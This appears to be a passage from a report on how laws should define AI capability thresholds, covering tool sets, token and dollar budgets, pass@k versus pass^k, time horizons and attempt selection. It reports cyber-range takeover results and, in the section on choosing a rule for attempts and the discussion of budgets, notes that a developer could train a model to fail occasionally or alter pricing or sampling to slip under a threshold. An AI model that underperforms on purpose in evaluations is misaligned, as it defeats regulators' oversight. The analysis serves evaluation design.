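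Under the third rule, the regulator sets a fixed list of tools. This has the same advantages as a prescribed scaffold, but the list may leave out tools that would improve a model's score. If it had contained only typed tools for office work, both models in the study by Mak and colleagues would have scored more than 20 points lower than with a plain command line.

A fixed list of tools works best as a reference configuration if it starts with a general command line in a sandbox and adds files, a browser and search over stored pages. The regulator can draw the rest from publicly available tools, revise the list once a year, and add any tool the developer supplies or plans to supply with the model. Accounts, payment and cloud computing should be simulated, with stated amounts. If the law concerns systems that act without an accomplice, the tester should run the tasks that use these resources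 again without them.

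## Inference budget: tokens, steps, money and time

A model with all the tools it needs can still fail a task because the scaffold stops it too soon. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' estimated time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at an 80 percent success rate, from about 2 hours to about 14. A law restricting models that can do a full day's skilled work would cover those models only if they were tested with the larger budget.

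### How extra computation helps

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it outputs. It can do more calculation on a problem by writing out intermediate results before it answers, because each result becomes part of the text it works from. In the software repair from the first section, a model might trace a wrong value back through three functions before it proposes a change.

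A larger budget also gives an agent more chances to check its work and undo failed changes. If the budget covers only one change, the agent cannot correct a wrong first guess.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had each model summarise the earlier part of the record whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. This allowed attempts on their five main benchmarks to run to between 5 and 30 million tokens.

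The gains varied widely between benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million increased the average score by 11.7 points, though the test used only 12 problems. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, the score rose by 0.3 points between 16,000 and 10 million tokens. Two software benchmarks also gained little, but their usual limits are already about 7 and 16 million tokens. UK AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Extra computation can also make answers worse. On HealthBench, models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one, so the score depended on which submission the tester counted.

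A tester can spend the same total on one long attempt or on several short ones. On Terminal-Bench, McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt of 10 million tokens with ten attempts of 1 million each. The long attempt succeeded 66 percent of the time, and at least one of the ten short ones succeeded 72 percent of the time. With a total below about 5 million tokens, the single attempt did better, because a tenth of the budget was too little to get anywhere. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts even at the largest budget. A law that states only a total therefore leaves the result open until it also states how testers may divide it. (The next section covers what should count as success when a model has several attempts.)

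### Token budgets in cybersecurity tests

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt under the higher limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have saved a few dollars per attempt but missed those tasks. Older models gained less from the extra tokens. The institute cautions that its samples were small, and that METR's results suggest some software tasks may not show the same steady gains.

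Longer tests came from a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a corporate network that an agent has to take over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance and moving from machine to machine. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The range is one of the two undefended networks from the previous section, and an agent faces no penalty for actions that a real security team would notice.

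With a limit of 100 million tokens, the first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and its average was still rising at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer version levelled off at a high average, short of all 32 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models in their comparison, also levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The other three were still improving. No model finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no completions.

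Low limits first hide an agent's ability to do long tasks, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take skilled humans longer. UK AISI fitted this relation to its own cybersecurity tasks and METR's software tasks, and got an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, where 1.0 means a task twice as long takes twice as many tokens. Its rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These figures rise faster than the fitted exponent implies, so the rule is too rough for setting a legal budget.

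The institute still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate their time horizons. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once the testers removed it. The limit is useful for comparing models because it makes them fail sometimes, but a law that used it would treat GPT-5.5 as unable to do a task that it does every time without the limit.

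The time allowed can change whether people or AI agents score higher. METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave human experts and AI agents the same seven machine learning research tasks. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Those agents ran on 2024 models, which used long budgets much less effectively than current models do.

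### Three hundred dollars per problem

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, limits how much money a model can spend on one of its hardest tests. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model has up to $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets software check a proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and four other models solved none. With a limit of $200, Astra would also have solved none if it had worked in the same way.

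OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged its work at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. In another attempt, Astra disproved a conjecture while the software's count was still below $300, but the actual cost was $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not credit Astra with this third problem. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because Astra paced its work using a tool that overstated its remaining budget.

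In further attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. For three of the five problems, every successful attempt cost at least $300. These attempts don't isolate the effect of the budget, since the number of tries and the scaffold also changed.

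The budget also has to cover formalising the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier OpenAI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model might find the right idea for $100 and run out of money while formalising it. Epoch AI's web page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the problems, shows that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. So failure at $300 was weak evidence that a problem was out of reach for AI in general, although those solvers were not limited to Astra.

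### What each unit leaves open

**Steps.** *SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents under limits of 10, 20 and 30 steps on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on imitation websites. The paper's own agent, which stores and reuses routines it has learned, completed 19.8, 36.9 and 42.7 percent of the tasks. SkillRL, the strongest competing method, completed 13.2, 26.4 and 31.6 percent. If a legal definition set a threshold of 35 percent, the paper's agent would meet it with 20 steps but not with 10, and SkillRL would not meet it at any of the three limits.

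The number of steps in a task depends on how a step is defined. He et al. counted every click and every piece of typing, including those inside a stored routine. Their agent needed 12.4 such actions per successful task but only 5.3 calls to the model that chose them, so a rule that counted calls would record fewer than half as many steps for the same work. Neither count limits how much a model reasons, because it can output 200 tokens or 20,000 before it clicks a button.

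**Tokens.** A token limit covers reasoning, but a large model does far more calculation per token than a small one, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Prices also vary widely by type of token. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, known as cached input, which includes most of the record that the scaffold resends at each step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that cached input made up 90 percent of the tokens and 27 percent of the cost in a set of coding tests at low reasoning effort. Output made up less than 4 percent of the tokens and more than half of the cost.

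A limit on all tokens therefore mostly restricts how often the scaffold resends the record, while a limit on output tokens mostly restricts how much the model writes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a related benchmark that allows 1 million output tokens per attempt. UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens of all kinds is 50 times as large, but it would include only about 1.8 million output tokens if output made up the same share as in the coding tests.

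**Time.** A wall-clock limit allows twice as much work if the provider serves the model twice as fast. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs that a 3.3-hour limit on Terminal-Bench amounted to about 7.3 million tokens, a figure that would be higher on faster hardware. A time limit also doesn't restrict how many copies of a model work at once, which a later section covers. A time limit makes sense when the harm depends on speed, as when an attacker has to finish before the defenders wake up. In Epoch AI's test, one of Astra's later solutions took 84 hours, so the 72-hour limit would have excluded it regardless of the dollar budget.

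**Money.** A budget set in money weights each kind of token by its price and can also cover paid tools. But the developer sets the prices. A company that wanted its model to stay below a legal threshold could double the list price before the test, and the same $300 would buy half as much work. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) avoids this kind of problem by pricing all token use at DeepSeek's rates of 23 September 2026, which were $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. At those rates, $300 always buys about 227 million input tokens or 76 million output tokens. The budget is then a weighted count of tokens that treats large and small models alike.

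### What a fixed sum buys as prices fall

If a law uses current prices instead, its budget buys more computation as prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT FutureTech research group, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year among models with the best performance for their price. Across all models, the price fell a little over half as fast.

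*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an index from the Oxford Internet Institute, shows a much slower decline. After adjustment for the models' rising capability, the estimated price per token fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall from January 2026 onwards. The data do not establish that the price of a completed task fell.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | What $300 would buy after two years, in today's prices |
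|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, slower rate | Factor of 5 | $7,500 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, faster rate | Factor of 10 | $30,000 |
| Zhu, per token | About 40 percent | About $830 |
| Zhu, per completed task | None established | $300 if prices stay level |

Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cheapest ways to get a given score, while Zhu covered list prices across the whole market, including those of models that few people would choose on cost. The 95 percent interval for Zhu's estimate would put the two-year figure anywhere from about $370 to $1,780. The cheapest route matters more for a legal threshold, since a person who wants a dangerous task done will look for it. But the MIT data end in November 2025 and come from short questions and software repairs, so they may not apply to attempts that run for days.

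Astra's most expensive Erdős solution cost $1,384. If costs fell fivefold each year, a similar solution would fit within a $300 budget after about a year. At Zhu's per-token rate, it would take three years. A threshold with a fixed dollar budget would then cover models that had been exempt, even though neither the law nor the models had changed. That is the right result if the law is concerned with what an attacker can afford, but it makes it harder for a regulator to compare scores from one year to the next.

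Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models, by contrast, rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. A fixed budget of $300 may therefore buy more of an old capability each year but still run out before the newest model has finished its work.

### When to stop

Suppose an older and a newer model each attempt the hundred software repairs from the first section, with the simple scaffold and one attempt per repair. The legal threshold is again 50 percent. The figures are invented, but the newer model gains more from a large budget, as in UK AISI's tests.

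| Tokens per attempt | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 30% | 36% |
| 1 million | 38% | 41% |
| 2 million | 46% | 44% |
| 4 million | 53% | 46% |
| 8 million | 58% | 47% |
| 16 million | 60% | 47% |
| 32 million | 60% | 47% |

A *fixed cap* is simple, cheap and the same for every model. With a cap of 2 million tokens, neither model crosses the threshold, but with 4 million, the newer one does. At 1 million, the older model appears more capable. The choice of cap therefore determines which models the law covers, and a cap that was generous when the law passed may be too low for models released a year later.

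Setting the budget as a *multiple of the human cost* gives longer tasks larger budgets, which fits UK AISI's finding that longer tasks need more tokens. If each repair takes a programmer two hours at $60 an hour, and the law allows the model a tenth of that cost, the model gets $12. At $2 per million tokens, that buys 6 million tokens, and the newer model crosses the threshold. At $8 per million, it buys 1.5 million, and the model stays below the threshold. This rule also permits much larger budgets than testers commonly use. An expert's eight-hour day at $100 an hour costs $800, while UK AISI spent an average of $10 per attempt.

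The cost of hiring a person for the task is a sensible spending limit for a law about jobs, because an employer has little reason to spend more than that on a model. It suits a law against misuse less well, since an attacker who can't hire an expert might spend three times the expert's fee on a model. Setting the limit also requires knowing what a person would cost. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of its cybersecurity tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and nobody can say how long a mathematician would need for a problem that has been open for decades.

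*Spending until the curve flattens* comes closest to measuring what a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues give a test for this. If *y*(*B*) is the score in percentage points with budget *B*, the growth at the limit is

*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

which is the number of points that a tenfold larger budget would add at the current pace. They call growth weak when *g* is below 1. The newer model's growth is about 17 at 8 million tokens, about 7 at 16 million and zero at 32 million, where the tester would stop and record 60 percent. With a hundred tasks and one attempt at each, a single extra repair already makes *g* about 3.3, so the test is met only if doubling the budget adds nothing at all. More attempts per task would make it less sensitive to luck.

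A flat score can also mislead at low budgets. In Epoch AI's official run, Astra's score stayed at zero until spending on one attempt reached $218. A tester who checked for growth at $100 and $200 would have found none and concluded that spending more would not help. This rule therefore needs a minimum budget. It also needs a maximum, because a score that rises by the same amount with every doubling of the budget doesn't flatten until it nears 100 percent.

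Irregular proposed stopping at the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This figure is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra money mostly goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. This method finds the most economical budget for a user, but a determined attacker would keep paying beyond that.

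*Reporting the whole curve* of score against budget preserves the most information and can be done with a single test at the largest budget. The tester lets every attempt run up to that budget, records how much of it each success used, and calculates the score at every smaller budget from those records. If the model can see its remaining budget, the scores at smaller budgets are only approximate, because it might have worked faster with less. The law still has to specify which point on the curve counts.

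These rules work better together. A law could set a starting cap for each task in tokens per hour of human work, weighted by a dated price list, and require the tester to report the curve up to that cap. If a model is below the line and its score is still growing, the tester would keep doubling the budget until the model crosses the line, the growth stops or the cost reaches a stated maximum. If the budget started at 2 million tokens, the newer model would cross the line after one doubling. The older one would remain exempt at 47 percent after three doublings, with much better evidence that the exemption is correct.

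## Number of attempts: one success, average success or success every time

Even with the same tools and inference budget, a model that tries the same task ten times will often succeed in some attempts and fail in others. A legal definition therefore has to specify how to count repeated attempts. In a 2026 test of 18 models on 507 business tasks, a 50 percent threshold covers 14 models if one success is enough, seven if the average counts, and none if the model must succeed every time.

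### Three measures of success

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of completing a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent. Then:

- pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, is *p*.
- pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k, and in every other case there is at least one success.
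- pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, is *p*^k.

| Chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 97.2% | 0.0006% |
| 0.9 | 90% | Over 99.99% | 34.9% |

A model that usually fails is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, and one that usually succeeds will probably fail at least once.

The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts (pass@k) approaches 100 percent as *k* grows, for any model with some chance of success. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 300. A law that covers any model that "can" complete a task and does not limit the number of attempts would therefore cover models that almost never complete it.

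### Two models with the same average

A model's chance of success can differ from task to task within a benchmark. Suppose Model A has a 50 percent chance of completing each task, while Model B always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest. Both hypothetical models average 50 percent.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

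Model A ranks far above Model B on pass@10 (at least one success in ten attempts) and far below it on pass^10 (success in all ten). More attempts don't help Model B, because it fails the same tasks each time. Model A will complete almost any task given enough attempts, but users can't rely on it to complete a particular task on any single attempt.

The average success rate alone is therefore not enough to calculate the other two measures. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that testers should calculate pass@k or pass^k for each task and then average the results. Putting Model B's 50 percent directly into the formula would give a pass@10 of 99.9 percent, about twice the correct figure. Likewise, the model in the earlier example goes from 10 to 72 percent with twelve attempts only if its chance of success is 10 percent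 on every task. If it always completes a tenth of the tasks and never completes the others, it stays at 10 percent however often it tries.

### Estimating the measures from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows *p* exactly. A tester runs the model *n* times on a task, counts *c* successes, and estimates the measures from those two numbers. Write (*n* choose *k*) for the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. The standard estimates for one task are:

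- pass@1: *c*/*n*
- pass@k: 1 − (*n* − *c* choose *k*)/(*n* choose *k*)
- pass^k: (*c* choose *k*)/(*n* choose *k*)

The last formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. A simpler method, the plug-in estimate, treats the observed success rate as the true rate and calculates (*c*/*n*)^k.

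The unbiased and plug-in estimates can be very different. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to pick eight of the ten runs, and only one includes all eight successes, so the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 percent. The plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 16.8 percent.

Agarwal and colleagues interpret the 2.2 percent as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten runs are too few to support such a precise claim. Nine successes would have given an estimate of 20 percent, and ten would have given 100 percent. The plug-in estimate changes less abruptly, but Milletarì and Kundu show that it is too high on average. If the agent's true success rate is 80 percent, the true pass^8 is 16.8 percent, but the plug-in estimate from ten runs averages about 29 percent.

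The methods give closer estimates as the number of runs increases. With 80 successes in 100 runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 15.6 percent and the plug-in estimate is still 16.8 percent. A law that uses pass^k should therefore require several times as many runs as *k* and specify which estimate to use.

Agarwal and colleagues' own data show that a single run can greatly change the estimate of pass^8, the chance that eight attempts all succeed. They tested a customer-support agent 16 times with each of several simulated customers who had different personalities. On one task, the agent had to check whether a customer was eligible for a refund. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of the 16 runs (88 or 94 percent), depending on the customer. The estimate of pass^8 was 23 percent with 14 successes and 50 percent with 15.

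### Eighteen models on business tasks

The 507 tasks come from Thinkingbox, a benchmark by researchers at Microsoft and four universities. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave each model 20 attempts per task. The tasks involve customer or staff requests in a shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, a bank and a consulting firm. A typical task is to change a booking under the company's rules. The agent talks to a simulated user, looks up records and makes changes. An attempt succeeds only if the company's database ends with all the required changes and no others. For 30 tasks, the final reply must also meet certain requirements.

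The table lists the fourteen models that exceed 50 percent on at least one measure. It leaves out versions that the researchers trained further, a practice covered in a later section.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks completed every time | Tasks never completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
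| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 102 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28% | 84.81% | 11.75% | 44 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.26% | 84.62% | 6.01% | 18 | 78 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66% | 84.22% | 4.60% | 16 | 80 |
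| GLM-5.1 | 33.19% | 69.82% | 4.75% | 14 | 153 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.94% | 78.50% | 3.83% | 12 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 56.21% | 15.53% | 70 | 222 |
| o3-pro | 19.31% | 61.54% | 1.25% | 4 | 195 |

If a law set its threshold at 50 percent, a pass@20 rule would cover all fourteen. A pass@1 rule would cover the first seven, from Claude Opus 5 to Qwen3.8-27B, and a pass^20 rule would cover none. The other four models, Grok-4.3, Qwen3.5-9B, Mistral-Large-3 and MiniMax-M2.5, fall below 50 percent on every measure.

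Astra and Kimi-K3 are real counterparts of the two invented models, with averages less than one percentage point apart. On 378 of the 507 tasks, Astra either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt, while Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408. With a 45 percent threshold, a pass^20 rule would cover only Opus 5 and Astra. It would leave out GPT-5.4, whose average is 7 points higher than Astra's. With a 75 percent threshold, a pass@20 rule would exempt Astra but cover Qwen3.6-27B, which fails two out of three attempts.

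The pass^20 column appears to mix two methods. With 20 attempts and *k* = 20, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks the model completed every time. Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimate because the unbiased one gives no credit for a task with 19 successes and so hardly separates the weaker models. Under the plug-in method, 19 successes in 20 count as 36 percent of a task and 18 as 12 percent, which raises GPT-5.4 from 25.2 to 30.6 percent. But the figure for Opus 5 equals 241 divided by 507, which suggests that its row gives no partial credit. Without partial credit, Astra would score 45.6 percent, and Opus 5's lead would be 2 points instead of 0.6. For a legal rule, the count of tasks completed every time is easier to check and explain.

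### Failures that come from outside the model

A pass^k rule is very sensitive to faults in the test. Thinkingbox counts software and connection errors as failed attempts. If such faults ended 1 percent of attempts at random, a model that never made a mistake would have a pass@1 of 99 percent but a pass^20 of only 82 percent.

The simulated user also adds variation, because another language model writes its replies and words them differently each time. In a check of 19,390 replies, automatic judges marked 6.3 percent as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim, such as a detail that was not in the user's instructions. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the marked replies they examined, so the true rate may be lower. But a false detail in one conversation out of twenty can be enough to make a model fail the task.

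*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each model three attempts at each of 300 tasks. When it made tools fail temporarily, the share of tasks a model completed at least once (pass@3) stayed fairly stable, but the share it completed all three times (pass^3) fell by up to 24 percentage points. Without the added failures, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest average score, so here too the best model depends on the measure.

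Unclear instructions also lower pass^k. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents repeatedly on the desktop tasks of OSWorld. A GPT-5 agent succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78 percent of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36 percent. Rewriting the instructions to state what the scoring program would check raised the agent's pass^3 from 45 to 58 percent. Some of its earlier failures apparently came from reasonable interpretations that the scoring program rejected. A pass^k rule therefore needs tasks with only one sensible reading, or it will count failures caused by ambiguous wording against the model.

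Randomness in the model's output also affects how often it succeeds every time. The program that picks each token can choose at random according to the model's probabilities, or always take the most likely token. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had three smaller models always use the most likely token, pass^3 rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for one and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for another, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for the third. All three still scored lower on pass^3 than on pass^1, so removing the randomness did not make them fully consistent.

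Under a pass@k rule, a developer could avoid a legal threshold by asking for a test with no randomness, so that extra attempts mostly repeat the first. The definition should therefore fix the randomness setting or require the one that customers normally use.

### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

Most of the time horizons quoted so far use a success rate of 50 percent. To find a model's horizon, METR runs the model on tasks that skilled people have completed or whose length METR has estimated. It then fits a curve of how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* describes the 50 percent horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent. METR also publishes the length at which it crosses 80 percent.

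A model's time horizons at 50 percent and 80 percent success can differ widely. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. A law covering models that "can" do one-hour tasks would therefore cover Opus 4.5 if "can" meant succeeding half the time, but not if it meant succeeding 80 percent of the time.

The curve has the form

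*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^b),

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that *b* is about 0.58. The model would then complete about 71 percent of one-hour tasks and 43 percent of eight-hour tasks. A horizon of nearly five hours therefore does not mean that the model completes everything shorter and nothing longer. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the horizon at 95 percent would be only about two minutes.

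That last figure is unreliable because the relation between task length and difficulty does not follow METR's curve closely. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. A small improvement could therefore move a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. Opus 4.5's horizon of 27 minutes at 80 percent success is within the 2-to-30-minute range, so a slightly different success requirement could change it a great deal.

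A time horizon is also based on average success, so it doesn't show whether a model completes half of the five-hour tasks every time or all of them half the time. A law that depends on this distinction has to use the results for each task.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 percent success standard does not address reliability at all. He was responding to METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, which put the model's time horizon at about 16 hours, and argued that an 80 or 95 percent standard would show plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks. His objection is much weaker for a task that a criminal can repeat until it works.

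A stricter standard is also easier to measure for the strongest models. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR needs some tasks that a model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its estimated 12-hour horizon. The horizon at an 80 percent success rate is shorter, and METR has more tasks of that length. METR has also added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

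### Three completions in ten

UK AISI's 32-step network attack, "The Last Ones", illustrates how these choices affect the result for a single dangerous task. The first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. The table applies a 50 percent threshold to the estimated chance of meeting each rule.

| Rule | First version (3 of 10) | Newer version (6 of 10) |
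|---|---|---|
| At least one success in ten attempts | Above | Above |
| At least one success in two attempts | 53%, above | 87%, above |
| Average of single attempts | 30%, below | 60%, above |
| Success in both of two attempts | 7%, below | 33%, below |
| Success in all ten attempts | Below | Below |

The first version crosses the threshold if it is allowed two attempts instead of one. Requiring two successes in a row exempts the newer version, even though it completes a 20-hour attack more than half the time.

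For this task, the rules that require only one success reflect the harm most closely. Suppose an attacker used the first version against ten separate companies with networks like the simulated one. With a 30 percent chance of success at each, the attacker would have a 97 percent chance of breaking into at least one and would break into three on average.

Attempts against a single company are less likely to be independent, because a failed attack may alert the defenders, who can then fix the weakness the next attempt would have used. A pass@10 figure from an undefended network therefore probably overstates the chance of at least one success in ten attempts against one well-defended target.

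Failed attempts can also leave damage in ordinary work. Across 12 models on Thinkingbox, 43 percent of failed attempts left an extra, unintended change in the company's records. The benchmark resets the database between attempts, but a real company would have to find and undo the change before trying again. Its chance of eventual success would be lower than pass@20, and it would bear any losses from the failures.

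### Choosing a rule for attempts

A pass^k rule suits a law that permits unsupervised use of a system, but it is a poor way to decide which models to restrict. A model with the same chance of success on every task needs a 96.6 percent success rate to score 50 percent on pass^20. A developer could train its model to fail one attempt in twenty at random, which would lower its pass^20 score to 36 percent but leave the model nearly as useful.

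An average success rate is harder to manipulate in this way, because an occasional failure barely changes it. It also needs fewer runs per task and does not depend on the choice of *k*. It suits a general autonomy threshold, which concerns whether a system can usually complete work on its own. But it can exempt a model that rarely succeeds at a task where one success would be disastrous.

For tasks where one success is enough, a law can use pass@k and derive *k* from what an attacker could afford. At UK AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, $1,000 would buy a hundred attempts. The tester need not run all hundred, but too few runs can miss a rare success. A model with a 3 percent chance of success per attempt has a 54 percent chance of failing twenty times in a row, but a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. The rule also assumes that the attacker can tell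 which attempt worked, which is easy with a break-in but not possible for every task.

A definition could combine the two rules. A model would cross the threshold if it averaged more than 50 percent on the general tasks, or if its estimated chance of at least one success in a stated number of attempts exceeded 50 percent on any task from a short list of dangerous ones. The first version of Mythos Preview would cross the threshold under the second rule if ten attempts were allowed. The law should also require the tester to publish the number of runs and successes for each task, so that anyone can apply a different rule to the results.

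## When nobody can tell which attempt succeeded

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A user benefits from the extra attempts only with a verifier, a check that can distinguish successful attempts from failed ones while the work is being done. Examiners can use a benchmark's hidden tests or answer key, but someone who gets twenty drafts of a contract from a model and has no lawyer lacks such a check. If that person picks a draft at random, it is no more likely to be good than if the model had written only one.

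### Ways to pick an attempt

Proof checkers and software tests check the work itself. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a mathematician can run a model a thousand times and keep whatever Lean accepts. Software tests are weaker because they cover only some of the cases a program will meet. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calls them imperfect verifiers because wrong solutions can pass. Correct solutions can also fail. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that 11.3 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, had tests that gave different results for the same solution. In CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

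Where no test exists, a user can rate each attempt with a learned scorer, a model trained on examples of good and bad answers. These scorers often do poorly on kinds of work that their training examples did not cover.

A majority vote picks the most common answer across attempts. It works for a number or a date but not for a repaired program, because two correct repairs rarely look the same. It also discards rare successes. If a model gives the right answer twice in twenty attempts and the same wrong answer eight times, the vote picks the wrong answer.

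A model can also judge its own attempts, but it may approve nearly all of them. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) describes a command-line task on which Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts but rated 31 as successes.

### Twenty attempts with different selectors

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a task and makes 20 independent attempts. A user with a perfect verifier gets a success 98.8 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^20), while a user who picks an attempt at random gets one 20 percent of the time.

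Now suppose the user has a selector that approves 80 percent of successful attempts and rejects 80 percent of failed ones. The user submits one of the approved attempts at random, or picks at random from all the attempts if none is approved. On average, 4 of the 20 attempts succeed, and the selector approves 3.2 of them. It also approves 3.2 of the 16 failures, so the user submits a success only about half the time. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a similar procedure for agents that operate a computer screen, but takes the approved attempt with the highest confidence rating.

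| Attempts | Perfect verifier | Selector right 95% of the time | Selector right 80% of the time | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 61% | 44% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 50% | 20% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 83% | 50% | 20% |

With an imperfect selector, extra attempts soon stop helping, because they add wrong approvals as fast as right ones. If *p* is the chance of success per attempt, *a* the chance that the selector approves a success and *b* the chance that it approves a failure, the result cannot rise above

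*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

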